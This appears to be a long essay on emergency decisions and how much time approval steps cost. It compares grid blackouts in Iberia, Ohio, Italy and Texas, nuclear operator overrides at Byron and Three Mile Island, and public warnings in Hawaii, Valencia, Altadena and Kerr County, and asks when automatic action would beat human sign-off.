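Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When large plants cut their output by about 500 MW after 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate that the plants absorbed about 100 megavars less, assuming a typical setting. The generation lost near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars. Each disconnection raised the voltage further, which made other plants disconnect to protect themselves.

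Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to low frequency, and the frequency fell noticeably only in the last few seconds. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on power lines, which raises the voltage. According to Red Eléctrica, this spread the voltage problem to the north of the country. Both the load-shedding scheme and the plan for damping oscillations were rules people had approved in advance, and each worsened a danger it was not meant to address.

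### How much the manual switching mattered

Operators had about ten minutes after the voltage began to recover, but only 57 seconds between the start of the fast voltage rise and the first large disconnection. About 22 seconds later, Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts its reactive power automatically could have limited the rise.

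The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the panel's report, quoted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN* (2026). An overvoltage must last more than 30 seconds to count on Europe's official incident scale, so this one did not qualify.

Prior approval would have failed in that last minute too. If software had proposed reconnecting ten reactors at 12:32:00 and waited for an answer on each, the operator would have had less than six seconds per reactor before the first plant disconnected, even if switching took no time.

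Whether automatic switching would have prevented the blackout is less clear. The panel lists manual switching as one cause among many and recommends automatic control of the reactors. Power Magazine reports that the panel's simulations also show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports having more reactors connected by 12:32, but it does not show that automating the switches would have been enough.

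Whether automatic reactors would have helped depends largely on their settings. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on the main network there was only 417.9 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and the panel wants it to adopt the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe. Reactors set to act at either limit would not have switched on at that substation before the first disconnection. To act in time, they would have needed a lower threshold or one based on how fast the voltage was rising.

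The ten minutes before 12:32 may therefore matter more than the final minute. Operators had time to reconnect more reactors by hand, but the voltage was still within limits and had been too low only minutes earlier, so they may have seen little reason to hurry. According to pv magazine, they also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

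Fast switching can leave operators less well informed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. Programs that test what would happen if equipment failed typically run every five to 15 minutes, so after that many changes their latest results may be out of date. EPRI notes that the public reports do not document which of these tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

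The companies involved disagree about what mattered most. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that the reactors worked correctly but could not make up for power stations that failed to control voltage as the rules required. In its simulation, described in *PRESENTACION INFORME OS INCIDENTE 28 DE ABRIL*, Spain would have kept its connection to France if those power stations had complied. The electricity companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest conventional generation and for not correcting a known weakness in voltage control, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026).

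Both sides have a financial interest in the answer, as do Iberdrola and Endesa, the two power companies that paid for EPRI's review. The panel found problems with the power stations, the reactors and the rules, but it did not set out to assign liability.

Some of the most useful decisions allowed much more time. According to EPRI, a power station reported the night before that it would be unavailable, and nobody replaced it. A person could have spent an hour deciding whether to replace it without causing any harm. The slowest approval was for a change in regulation. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Red Eléctrica had already recognized that renewable plants needed to help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements.

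Spain has since made more of its voltage control automatic. By October 2026, Red Eléctrica had enabled about 15,000 MW of renewable plants to provide it, which is 46% of the capacity that could do so (Acosta 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Automatic switching of reactors and similar equipment is well established elsewhere. France uses it for about half of such equipment, according to EPRI. In Sweden, 35 devices switched in quick succession after a seven-second fault, too fast for a control room to have approved each action, and this helped prevent a collapse.

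### An hour without alarms in Ohio

The operators in Ohio on 14 August 2003 had far more time to act than those in Spain, but did not know they needed to. The joint US–Canadian task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004) reports that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a local electricity company, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The operators did not realise this, so they took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

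Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other lines took on the extra power and became overloaded. At about 4:06 p.m. another major line disconnected, and within about seven minutes the failure had spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. Around 50 million people lost power.

Neighbouring grid operators and customers noticed some of the trouble and phoned FirstEnergy, but its operators did not put the reports together in time. The company's computer staff had restarted a failed server without checking with the operators that the alarms were working again.

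The task force judged that by about 3:46 p.m. only cutting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and that even this might have been too late. Nobody tried it, and removing an approval step would have made no difference because nobody had proposed the cut. Software that relied on the same alarm system would probably not have produced a proposal either.

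The operators needed a clear signal that the alarms had failed, such as an on-screen clock showing when the software last checked the grid. Relays that cut off customers when local voltage is too low would also have worked without the control room's alarms, and NERC later asked the industry to consider installing more of them in large cities.

### Telephone calls between Switzerland and Italy

In Italy's blackout six weeks later, the operators knew of the danger but spent most of the time they had arranging a response. At 3:01 a.m. on 28 September 2003, a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy disconnected after current jumped to a tree. This overloaded a second Swiss line, which could safely carry the extra power for only about 15 minutes.

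UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor, described what followed in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout in Italy* (2004). Swiss coordinators phoned the Italian control room at 3:11 and asked it to reduce imports by 300 MW, which it had done by 3:21. The reduction and further measures inside Switzerland did not relieve the second line enough, and it failed at 3:25. Italy lost its other connections to the European grid within seconds, and almost the whole country was without power less than three minutes later.

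The operators used ten minutes before the call and ten more to carry out the request, although the line had a 15-minute limit. UCTE criticised the lack of urgency. The 300 MW requested was also too little. Italian power stations were using more than 3,000 MW at the time to pump water uphill for later use, and stopping those pumps would have helped much more.

Stopping pumps especially suits advance authorisation because it leaves no household without power and operators can restart the pumps later. If the two countries had agreed that the loss of the first line would automatically stop the Italian pumps, nobody would have needed to phone. Spain's automatic scheme already disconnects pumps before other customers, although this did not help with the excessive voltage in 2025.

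### A quick order and an incomplete list in Texas

In February 2021, Texas operators ordered power cuts in time to save the grid, without needing a superior to approve the amount. But the shortage continued, and the cuts grew to a total of 20,000 MW and lasted nearly three days.

The quick order to cut power could not protect gas sites that were missing from the lists of protected customers. Someone could have found those omissions on any working day before the storm. Spending another two minutes on the order would only have brought the grid closer to its limit. In 2021 the state legislature passed laws requiring regulators to identify gas facilities that are critical in an energy emergency.

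The official inquiry also found that utilities should, where possible, avoid using the same lines for manual and automatic load shedding. If operators have already cut off a district by hand, an automatic relay on the same line cannot reduce the load any further. A person who orders a power cut may therefore unknowingly weaken the automatic protection, unless planners have kept the two sets of lines separate.

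The table compares the four failures. Its last column lists measures that people could have agreed on without time pressure, though any of them might have failed to prevent the harm.

| Failure | Time operators had | What was missing | What people could have settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | about an hour from the first of the three line failures to the cascade | working alarms | automatic load shedding at low voltage around Cleveland |
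| Italy, 2003 | about 24 minutes between the two line failures | a large enough response, agreed in time | stopping pumps when the first line fails |
| Texas, 2021 | nine minutes at low frequency | complete lists of gas sites | which sites to protect |
| Iberia, 2025 | 57 seconds from the start of the fast rise to the first large disconnection | enough reactive power control that acts by itself | automatic reactors and more plants that control voltage |

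Texas is the only case in which a fast decision in the control room clearly saved the grid. A faster response might also have saved Italy's grid, but only if the operators had asked for a much larger reduction.

### When operators overrode automatic systems

Operators sometimes do better than an automatic system because they can use evidence that its designers left out. On 30 January 2012, part of the connection between the grid and the Byron nuclear power station in Illinois broke, cutting off one of the three phases of current, which travel on separate conductors. The reactor shut down automatically, but the relays that should have switched the safety equipment to backup power did not respond, because they acted only if the voltages between two pairs of phases were both low, and one was still normal.

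The safety equipment therefore stayed connected to a faulty supply, and several motors shut down to protect themselves. According to the US nuclear regulator's *Design Vulnerability in Electric Power System* (NRC, 2012), the operators identified the missing phase after about eight minutes and disconnected the station from the grid by hand. This cut the voltage to zero, so the emergency diesel generators started automatically. The operators were right to disconnect the outside supply, which the relays had left connected.

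At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators wrongly overrode a system that was protecting the reactor. Water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, and a misleading light helped to hide the problem. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the lost water. A few minutes after the accident started, the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

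They did so because an instrument showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that helps control pressure in the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. But the level there was a poor guide to how much water covered the reactor core, which later overheated and partly melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on.

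The commission also blamed the operators' training, procedures and control room. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at another American plant, Davis-Besse, where operators had also reduced the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had warned about this, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

The two crews' actions had different effects on the remaining protection. At Byron, disconnecting the grid supply started another safety system, while at Three Mile Island, reducing the flow removed protection. Both crews had only minutes and were interpreting confusing instruments, so the contrast does not simply show that one was careful and the other careless. British nuclear guidance, which lets operators start a safety system early but not stop one that is still needed, would have favoured the right action in both cases.

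That rule is harder to apply to a power grid, where one action can reduce one danger and increase another. In Spain, connecting more lines helped reduce oscillations but left less margin against high voltage. A good approval screen would show both effects, but someone would need to have anticipated the second.

### Who may cut off customers without asking

A control-room operator who must phone a manager before cutting power to a city faces an approval step much like those required of automated systems. The manager may not answer, or may know less about the grid than the operator.

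North American rules have long tried to keep grid operators from having to wait for approval in an emergency. A former NERC standard, PER-001, required operating staff to have the authority to act in real time to keep the grid stable. Evidence of compliance included written procedures allowing them to cut off customers "without obtaining approval from higher-level personnel". NERC has since retired that standard, but its current ones require grid operators to act to keep the system reliable and to have plans for manual load shedding that can work fast enough for the emergency.

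The European Commission's emergency regulation gives the grid company the power to disconnect customers manually, but lets the company decide which employee may use it. A company that wants fast action should therefore explicitly authorize the person on shift.

An operator with formal authority to shed load (deliberately cut power to some customers) may still hesitate, because those customers will be angry and no one will see the blackout that was prevented. The US–Canadian task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. This protection would remove one reason for delay, and it seems fair as long as someone reviews the decision afterwards.

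The same problem can affect less drastic measures. EPRI reviewed recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica and a local grid company on the day of the Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica's operators mentioned that the south was short of power stations that could control voltage, and that the market order, which puts cheaper plants first, limited their options. The recordings do not show whether they believed they were allowed to depart from that order. EPRI has seen similar reluctance in other recent incidents worldwide, although its clients in this case had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's decisions.

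Very detailed regulation may make operators more hesitant. *INFORME DE RECOMENDACIONES Y MEDIDAS PROPUESTAS A RAÍZ DEL INCIDENTE ELÉCTRICO* (2026), from the Spanish energy regulator CNMC, warns that such regulation can limit operators' ability to act, but also notes that Spain already had rules and mechanisms for securing the electricity supply. If so, operators may have needed both new powers and clearer permission to use the ones they had.

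### The emergencies that nobody investigates

Blackout investigations give a distorted picture of manual control because they start from cases that went badly wrong. The power engineer Keith Bell, quoted by UKERC, estimates that there are one or two major outages a year somewhere in the world, and believes that grid operators mostly run their systems securely. Successful interventions rarely get a public report, while the panel's report on the Iberian blackout is 472 pages long.

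Suppose, for illustration, that operators deal with 1,000 rapid voltage rises by switching reactors by hand, and ten of them end in a blackout. Manual switching would appear in all ten blackout investigations, but this would not show that it is dangerous, because operators also switched by hand in the 990 cases that ended well. To judge whether automatic switching is safer, we would need to know how often it fails in similar conditions. France has automated about half of its equipment, so it might be a good place to compare the two, as long as the analysis allowed for differences between substations.

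The distortion can also favour people. When automation prevents a failure in half a second, the event may be recorded only in the control room's log. The same is true when an operator stops a faulty automatic action and nothing happens. Byron is well documented partly because nuclear plants have to report such events even when nobody is hurt.

Investigators also know what happened next. When operators disconnected reactors at 12:19, the voltage was low, and leaving them connected would have pushed it lower. The decision looks like a mistake in hindsight because the grid needed the reactors at 12:32. A fairer test would show other operators the same screens up to 12:19, without telling them what came next, and count how many would also disconnect the reactors.

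According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends that grid companies routinely examine unexpected generator disconnections during normal operation to find faulty settings before a major failure. The companies could also routinely review operators' interventions, including those in cases that ended well, and record when the first warning appeared, when someone decided and when the action took effect.

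## Public warnings sent by mistake and warnings sent too late

Public warnings leave a clearer record than most actions in a grid control room, because everyone who received one by phone can see when it arrived. In the four cases below, people rather than machines proposed the warnings, so the cases are evidence about authorisation rather than software quality. A message drafted by a program would have had to wait for the same official, but the official might have treated it differently because a colleague is easier to question than a program.

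The table splits each delay into detection, decision, authorisation and execution. Several of the figures depend on disputed accounts.

| Warning | Detection | Decision | Authorisation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii 2018, correcting a false alert | 1 minute | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Valencia 2024, flood alert | overlapped with the other steps | 78 minutes | up to 90 minutes | 3 minutes |
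| West Altadena 2025, evacuation orders | 83 minutes or more | 42 minutes, with authorisation | included in the 42 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Kerr County 2025, flood alert | unclear | unclear | 1 minute | 40 minutes |

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, the night supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's warning centre began an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The supervisor played colleagues a recording that included the word "exercise" but also, by mistake, "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", according to preliminary findings from the FCC (2018), the US communications regulator. One officer, who later claimed to have believed the attack was real, chose a live missile alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state received an alert to seek shelter from a ballistic missile.

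The software's question was a very weak approval step, because the person who had chosen the alert answered it a moment later with the same mistaken belief. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), recommended that the question name the action, for example by asking whether to send a "real world" alert. This would help someone who had clicked on the wrong line, but not someone who thought a missile was coming.

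A second officer would probably have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told the US Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that nobody else on duty thought the attack was real. The others had heard the same recording, so a second officer who understood it correctly would not have needed another source of information. Some shifts may already have required two people for a missile alert, but Hara (2018) found in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* that not all of them did, and that the software could not enforce the rule.

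### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency's staff knew almost at once that the alert was false. They told a caller so at 8:07 and the governor at 8:09. By 8:10 the head of the state's defence department had confirmed with the US military's Pacific Command that nobody had launched a missile, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018).

The officer who had sent the alert did not respond to an instruction to cancel it, so a colleague took over the mouse and cancelled it at about 8:12. This stopped the alert from reaching more phones but did not notify the people who had already received it.

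For the next 15 minutes, staff phoned county officials and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20. MPR News (2018) reported that the governor shared it at 8:24 and blamed the delay on not knowing his Twitter password. The correction did not reach most of the phones that had received the alert.

At 8:26 a manager phoned FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs the national alert network, and got no answer. The manager called again at 8:30, and FEMA agreed with the type of message the manager had chosen. The manager then logged in from elsewhere, wrote the correction and sent it at 8:45. Seeking agreement therefore took at most five of the 38 minutes, while writing and sending the message took about 14.

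Accounts differ on why the manager called. Oliveira concluded that the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA. That day, the agency announced that it had sent the correction after getting FEMA's "authorization". But DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) reports that officials later told federal inspectors they had known they did not need permission and only wanted advice. FEMA had also asked the agency to change "authorization" to "guidance" in its account of the day. The calls took the same few minutes whatever the reason for them, and a mistaken belief about permission does little to explain why nobody called FEMA for the first 19 minutes.

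The delay happened mainly because nobody had prepared a correction. Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but it had no step for a false alert. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira judged that the delay would not have happened if they had finished preparing it in the previous two months.

### The two-person rule

Within hours, the agency began requiring two people to activate or verify every missile alert, including tests. It also added a command to cancel an alert within seconds. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* describes the new arrangement as validation by two credentialed officers and a ready-made correction. The FCC recommended a second person more narrowly, for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population.

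The rule causes little delay when both officers are in the same room, because a colleague who has heard the same phone call can answer in a few seconds. Hawaii's officials estimated at the time that people would have roughly 12 to 15 minutes between a real alert and the impact. But the second officer may be elsewhere. The warning centre had four vacant posts in 2018, and its day supervisor was out of the room on the morning of the false alert. If the software held a real missile alert until a second officer appeared, the rule could do much more harm than the mistake it prevents.

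A quick correction also reduces the need for approval. If the agency had corrected its message after one minute, the false alert would still have frightened people, but fewer would have had time to abandon their cars or say goodbye to their families. The correction needs a check of its own, because a false "all clear" during a real attack could be deadly. In Hawaii, the call to Pacific Command provided that check by 8:10.

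Sending every alert through FEMA would not have been a good substitute. DHS OIG counted 1,030 authorities that could send alerts and only 24 staff in the FEMA office that supports them. Those staff see the messages but know nothing about the local emergency, so they cannot tell a mistaken flood warning from a correct one. Five senators proposed making the federal government solely responsible for missile warnings, which could remove a step because the military would detect the missile in any case.

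### Valencia: three hours of discussion

In Hawaii, one person could send an alert too easily, but during the Valencia floods of 29 October 2024, a group of officials took almost three hours to send one. The floods killed 233 people (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *Dos años de la DANA*), and many of them died before the warning reached their phones.

The warning depended on ES-Alert, Spain's system for sending a message to every phone in an area. The regional emergency committee included Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, and Jorge Suárez, a senior official in the emergency service. Most of what is known about the delay comes from testimony by them and other participants, several of whom have an incentive to blame someone else.

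| Time | What happened, mainly according to Suárez |
|---|---|
| about 5:15 p.m. | officials discuss using ES-Alert |
| 5:45 | Suárez finishes a handwritten draft |
| 6:00 | Pradas suspends the remote part of the meeting for an hour |
| 6:38 | a technician enters the finished text into the system |
| 6:43 | the river authority emails a warning about the Poio ravine |
| after 7:00 | the committee learns of the flooding there |
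| 8:08 | officials give the final go-ahead |
| 8:11 | the alert goes out |
| 8:57 | a second alert tells people to stay home and move to higher floors |

The discussion began because a dam at the Forata reservoir was in danger of failing. Suárez's draft told people to move to higher floors. According to Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas and the Fire* (2025), Suárez testified that José Miguel Basset, then the provincial fire chief, objected that the message would alarm people and make them flee their towns. Basset also wanted an expert to review the wording.

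Basset largely confirmed this in court, as reported in Ara's *The fire chief during the DANA storm admits he raised doubts*. The fear was that people would take to the roads and be trapped there. He denied delaying the draft by more than ten minutes, and said that the officials had agreed on a text by 6:13 p.m., which made the later delay "incomprehensible".

The dispute over what happened after 6:38 matters more. By Suárez's account, Pradas and two other officials halted the message because they wanted to tell the mayors first. Pradas also doubted whether a regional minister had the legal power to confine people to their homes, and asked for softer wording about avoiding travel. There were also changes to the spelling of Valencian words, including the name of the province.

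Pradas's lawyers reply that the legal discussion ran in parallel and that neither it nor the spelling changes caused any delay. Pradas also claims she first saw a draft shortly before 7 p.m. But a technician who helped prepare the alert testified that Pradas had ordered that nothing go out without her authorisation, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*.

Suárez's account has changed. In May 2025, The Olive Press' *Emergency services considered sending DANA alert an hour and a half before* reported testimony that Suárez had first considered the alert at 6:36 p.m. Video of the meeting that became available later supports the earlier time. The same article says the alert was also delayed because phone calls between Suárez and the employee who had to send it kept cutting out.

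The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, says the first discussion took place at 5:20 p.m. According to Diari Valencia's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case*, the judge found the system was working and the technical validation took only 2 minutes and 35 seconds. She attributes part of the delay to legal consultations and drafting the message in Valencian.

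### What faster approval would have changed

Up to 90 minutes passed between the finished text and the final go-ahead, but not all of that time was spent waiting for approval. After 7 p.m., officials learned that the Poio ravine was flooding and had to extend the alert to a much larger area. The 6:38 text concerned the Forata dam and the Magro river, but the Poio caused the vast majority of the deaths. Sending the text at once might have saved people along the Magro, but would not necessarily have warned the towns where most victims lived.

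Even so, the argument over the first message probably delayed the second. The emergency number received 2,438 calls between 5 and 6 p.m., and the Poio was overflowing from about 6 p.m. The river authority's 6:43 email did not reach the committee. A manager explained that nobody had forwarded it because five people from the river authority were already attending the meeting. But Pradas had suspended the remote session, through which state agencies took part, from 6 to 7 p.m. The officials debating the wording of the first warning were therefore cut off from people who might have told them that they needed a second.

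The long review also did not improve the message. The 8:11 alert asked people to avoid travelling but left out the advice to move upstairs, which Suárez's draft had included two and a half hours earlier. Someone who stayed in a ground-floor flat or went down to the garage could follow the alert and still drown. Marco (2026), in *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"*, reports that the judge considers confinement the wrong measure for ground floors and garages.

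Basset's concern about the roads was reasonable, because moving water can sweep a car away and many people die in floods while driving. But it was a reason to write "do not drive, go upstairs", which takes a minute, rather than to delay the warning. A vaguer fear of panic is a weaker reason to wait, because sociologists who study disasters have long found that people who receive a warning are more likely to hesitate and look for confirmation than to panic.

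Whether a timed veto would have helped depends on whose testimony is right. If Pradas and the other officials stopped a finished message, as Suárez claims, they could have vetoed it just as easily. If Pradas had not yet seen a draft, as she claims, the message would have gone out when the countdown ended. A rule agreed before the storm would have helped in both cases, provided it settled who could send the alert, whether they had to phone the mayors first, and what the message could legally ask people to do.

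The court has not decided who was responsible. Pradas and her former deputy, Emilio Argüeso, are under investigation. RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the judge saw "clear indications" that they could have prevented deaths in one district of the city of Valencia. She had earlier refused to drop the case against Pradas, citing an "unbearable delay" in alerting the public, according to Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*.

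The former regional president, Carlos Mazón, has legal protection as a member of the regional parliament. Marco's *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (2026) describes him as taking part in the case as a kind of potential suspect. The investigation will continue until at least April 2027, according to Crònica Camp de Túria's *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió* (2026). The investigation also covers why nobody was watching the ravines, a detection problem that faster approval would not have solved.

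### Evacuation orders in west Altadena

The Eaton Fire broke out near Los Angeles at 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025. The county ordered people to evacuate the part of Altadena east of Lake Avenue that evening, but did not send orders to the part west of it until 3:25 a.m. According to LAist, nineteen people died in the fire, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue.

In Los Angeles County, fire and police commanders at the incident chose which zones to evacuate, and the county's Office of Emergency Management then sent the alerts. The county's account, taken from a review by the consultancy McChrystal Group, can be used to divide the delay roughly between these two steps.

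The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue was at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18 a.m., firefighters reported by radio that the fire seemed to be moving west along the foothills, and commanders began to consider more evacuations. At about 3:00, they told the Office of Emergency Management to send orders, which it did at 3:25. The radio report came 83 minutes after the first confirmed building fire. Commanders then took about 42 minutes to choose the zones and authorise the orders, and staff took about 25 minutes to send them. Los Angeles County does not explain why the last step took so long.

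Commanders may have had an earlier chance to order the evacuation. Fire staff in Altadena recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that the county evacuate the foothills as far as the neighbouring city of La Cañada. The commanders did not recall this. If the staff's account is accurate, the orders came about four hours after their suggestion.

That account is now less certain because another investigation found text messages from the same night. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), amended as a result in May 2026, now places the phone call at 11:23 p.m. and the texts at 11:30 and 11:32. The texts contained a request for evacuations "all along the foothill" but named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders. They did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. The caller may still have suggested a larger evacuation by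 phone, but the written record does not confirm it.

Any approval step that depends on a phone call has this problem. If field staff had sent the request as a list of zones that commanders had to accept or refuse, the reviewers would know what the staff asked for, and the commanders might have noticed any missing zones at the time.

The investigators broadly defend the commanders. Strong winds had grounded all aircraft since 6:45 p.m., so nobody could watch the fire from above, and satellite images suggest that the main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until after 5 a.m. The Los Angeles County Fire Department reported that the other investigation, by the consultancy Citygate, found no misconduct or delay in the decisions about west Altadena, but the department had commissioned that investigation. A separate report for the state found that the fire was moving towards west Altadena earlier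 than officials had believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025). Embers can also set houses alight well ahead of the main front, so the front's arrival after 5 a.m. is a poor measure of how much time people had.

California's attorney general has since opened a civil rights investigation into whether the late orders harmed a historically Black community (AP, *California announces investigation into delayed evacuation orders during LA-area wildfire*, 2026). A fixed rule for when to evacuate a zone would have made it easier to tell whether officials treated the two sides of the town alike.

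### An alert to ten million people

Two days later, on 9 January, the county made the opposite mistake. An evacuation warning meant for people near the new Kenneth Fire went to phones across the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. A correction followed about 20 minutes later.

A congressional report concluded that the operator had marked the right area, but that the software probably lost the boundary while sending the alert to the national alert network. A second person checking the operator's screen would have approved the message, because the screen was correct. The check needed to come later, after the network had received the alert. Software could compare the number of people about to receive the message with the number in the area the operator had drawn, and hold the alert if the first number were hundreds of times larger.

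Federal inspectors had found a related weakness in 2018, after the Hawaii alert. FEMA recommended, but did not require, that alert software let users preview or cancel a message. FEMA agreed to add these functions to its agreements with local authorities. A preview helps only if it shows the message as the network will deliver it, including the area it will be sent to.

Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* found no "single point of failure" in the county's warnings during the fires and instead blamed outdated policies, inconsistent practices and weak communications. One of its main recommendations was to make clear who decides on evacuation warnings and orders.

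### Kerr County: one minute to approve, forty to send

On 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, before dawn and killed more than 100 people. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatchers to send a phone alert telling residents of the riverside community of Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. A dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it.

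According to testimony given after that exchange became public, the supervisor approved the alert within a minute, and sending it took another 40 minutes. Until then, approval had looked like the obvious cause of the delay. Only two dispatchers were on duty, and they were also answering emergency calls, which could explain much of the 40 minutes. Letting them send the alert without approval would have saved at most a minute. A message written beforehand, or a third person to send it, might have saved most of the rest.

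News reports give a delay of about 90 minutes. Measured from 4:22, that puts the alert at about 5:52, whereas the testimony implies about 5:03. The figures probably differ because the testimony gives the time until dispatchers sent the message, while the reports seem to give the time until residents received it. The county's alert service mainly reached people who had signed up, and at least one resident reported receiving nothing until after 10 a.m. Checking the service's delivery log could settle the question. Even if the longer figure is right, it doesn't suggest that the supervisor took more than a minute.

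The National Weather Service had already sent a flash flood warning to phones at 1:14 a.m. and a more urgent one at 4:03, without needing a county official's approval. Many people were asleep or had no signal. A faster local alert would have faced the same problems, although more specific advice might have persuaded some of the people it reached to leave.

### Do people ignore warnings after a false alarm?

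Officials who hesitate to send a warning often worry that people will stop listening. McGinnis told the Senate that false alerts can weaken public trust and so endanger people in later emergencies. This is plausible, but the testimony includes no measurements. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because there are thousands of them and about three in four are false.

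In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people, after adjusting for other differences. More false alarms did about as much harm as shorter notice, so accepting more false alarms to give longer notice, or the reverse, would not clearly save lives.

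Surveys give mixed results on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found no such relationship. Their respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Both surveys found that people had little idea of the actual false-alarm rate where they lived, which makes it harder to see how that rate would change their behaviour.

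The effect probably exists in some places, but it seems too small to justify a long delay. Suppose 1,000 people live in the path of a flood, and a late warning leaves only 200 of them time to get upstairs. An earlier warning gives everyone time, and 600 take the advice. If past false alarms halved that number to 300, the early warning would still help more people. The result would be different if a careful review took two minutes and left almost everyone enough time. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

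Tornado research may also underestimate the harm from an alert like Hawaii's. After a false tornado warning, people can usually see that a dangerous storm was nearby, but in Hawaii there was never a missile. People can also switch off most alerts on their phones, as McGinnis notes. Someone who does so after getting a message meant for people near a fire 50 kilometres away will not get the next alert, even if they would have trusted it.

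### Flood and fire warnings without approval

Earthquake warnings already reach the public without human approval, but floods and fires usually leave time for a person to review a warning first. That time can be wasted, as it was in Valencia. Software had done part of the detection there, and the river authority automatically emailed emergency agencies about water levels in the ravines. The public warning still depended on someone reading the email, passing it on and persuading the committee to act.

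A system that warns the public directly could use the same gauges. Officials would choose a water level for each ravine and write the message in advance, including the advice to go upstairs and stay out of garages. When the water reached that level, the system would either send the message at once or give a duty officer a few minutes to veto it. If the Poio alert had gone out with the 6:43 email, people would have received it 88 minutes earlier, and a lower threshold might have given them more time.

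Gauges can fail when people most need them. The flood reportedly swept away the gauge on the Poio shortly before 7 p.m. A system that treated missing data as normal would then have issued no warning, so designers would have to decide how it should interpret a sudden loss of signal after a rapid rise in the water.

Some places already use simple automatic warnings. In Comfort, a Texas town downstream of Kerr County, a siren can sound automatically when a gauge on a nearby creek reaches a set level, and firefighters can also start it by hand. Nobody died in Comfort in the July 2025 flood, but this is weak evidence for automatic triggering, because the water arrived hours later than in Kerr County and firefighters also went out to warn people. There seem to be few published tests that compare automatic flood warnings with human-approved ones on both false alarms and minutes gained.

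Wildfire warnings are harder to automate. In west Altadena, emergency calls reported fire west of Lake Avenue starting at 10:50 p.m., more than four and a half hours before the evacuation orders went out. None of the addresses in those calls appears in the official damage records, so a system that acted on the calls would have sent what looked like a false alarm, but it would also have given people several more hours to leave.

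An authority could test such a system by running it through several flood or fire seasons without sending anything to the public, and recording when it would have issued warnings. It could then compare those times with when officials decided, and check the warnings against where the water or fire went. The test would not measure how people respond to the messages, but it would show how much delay approval adds and how many mistaken warnings it prevents.
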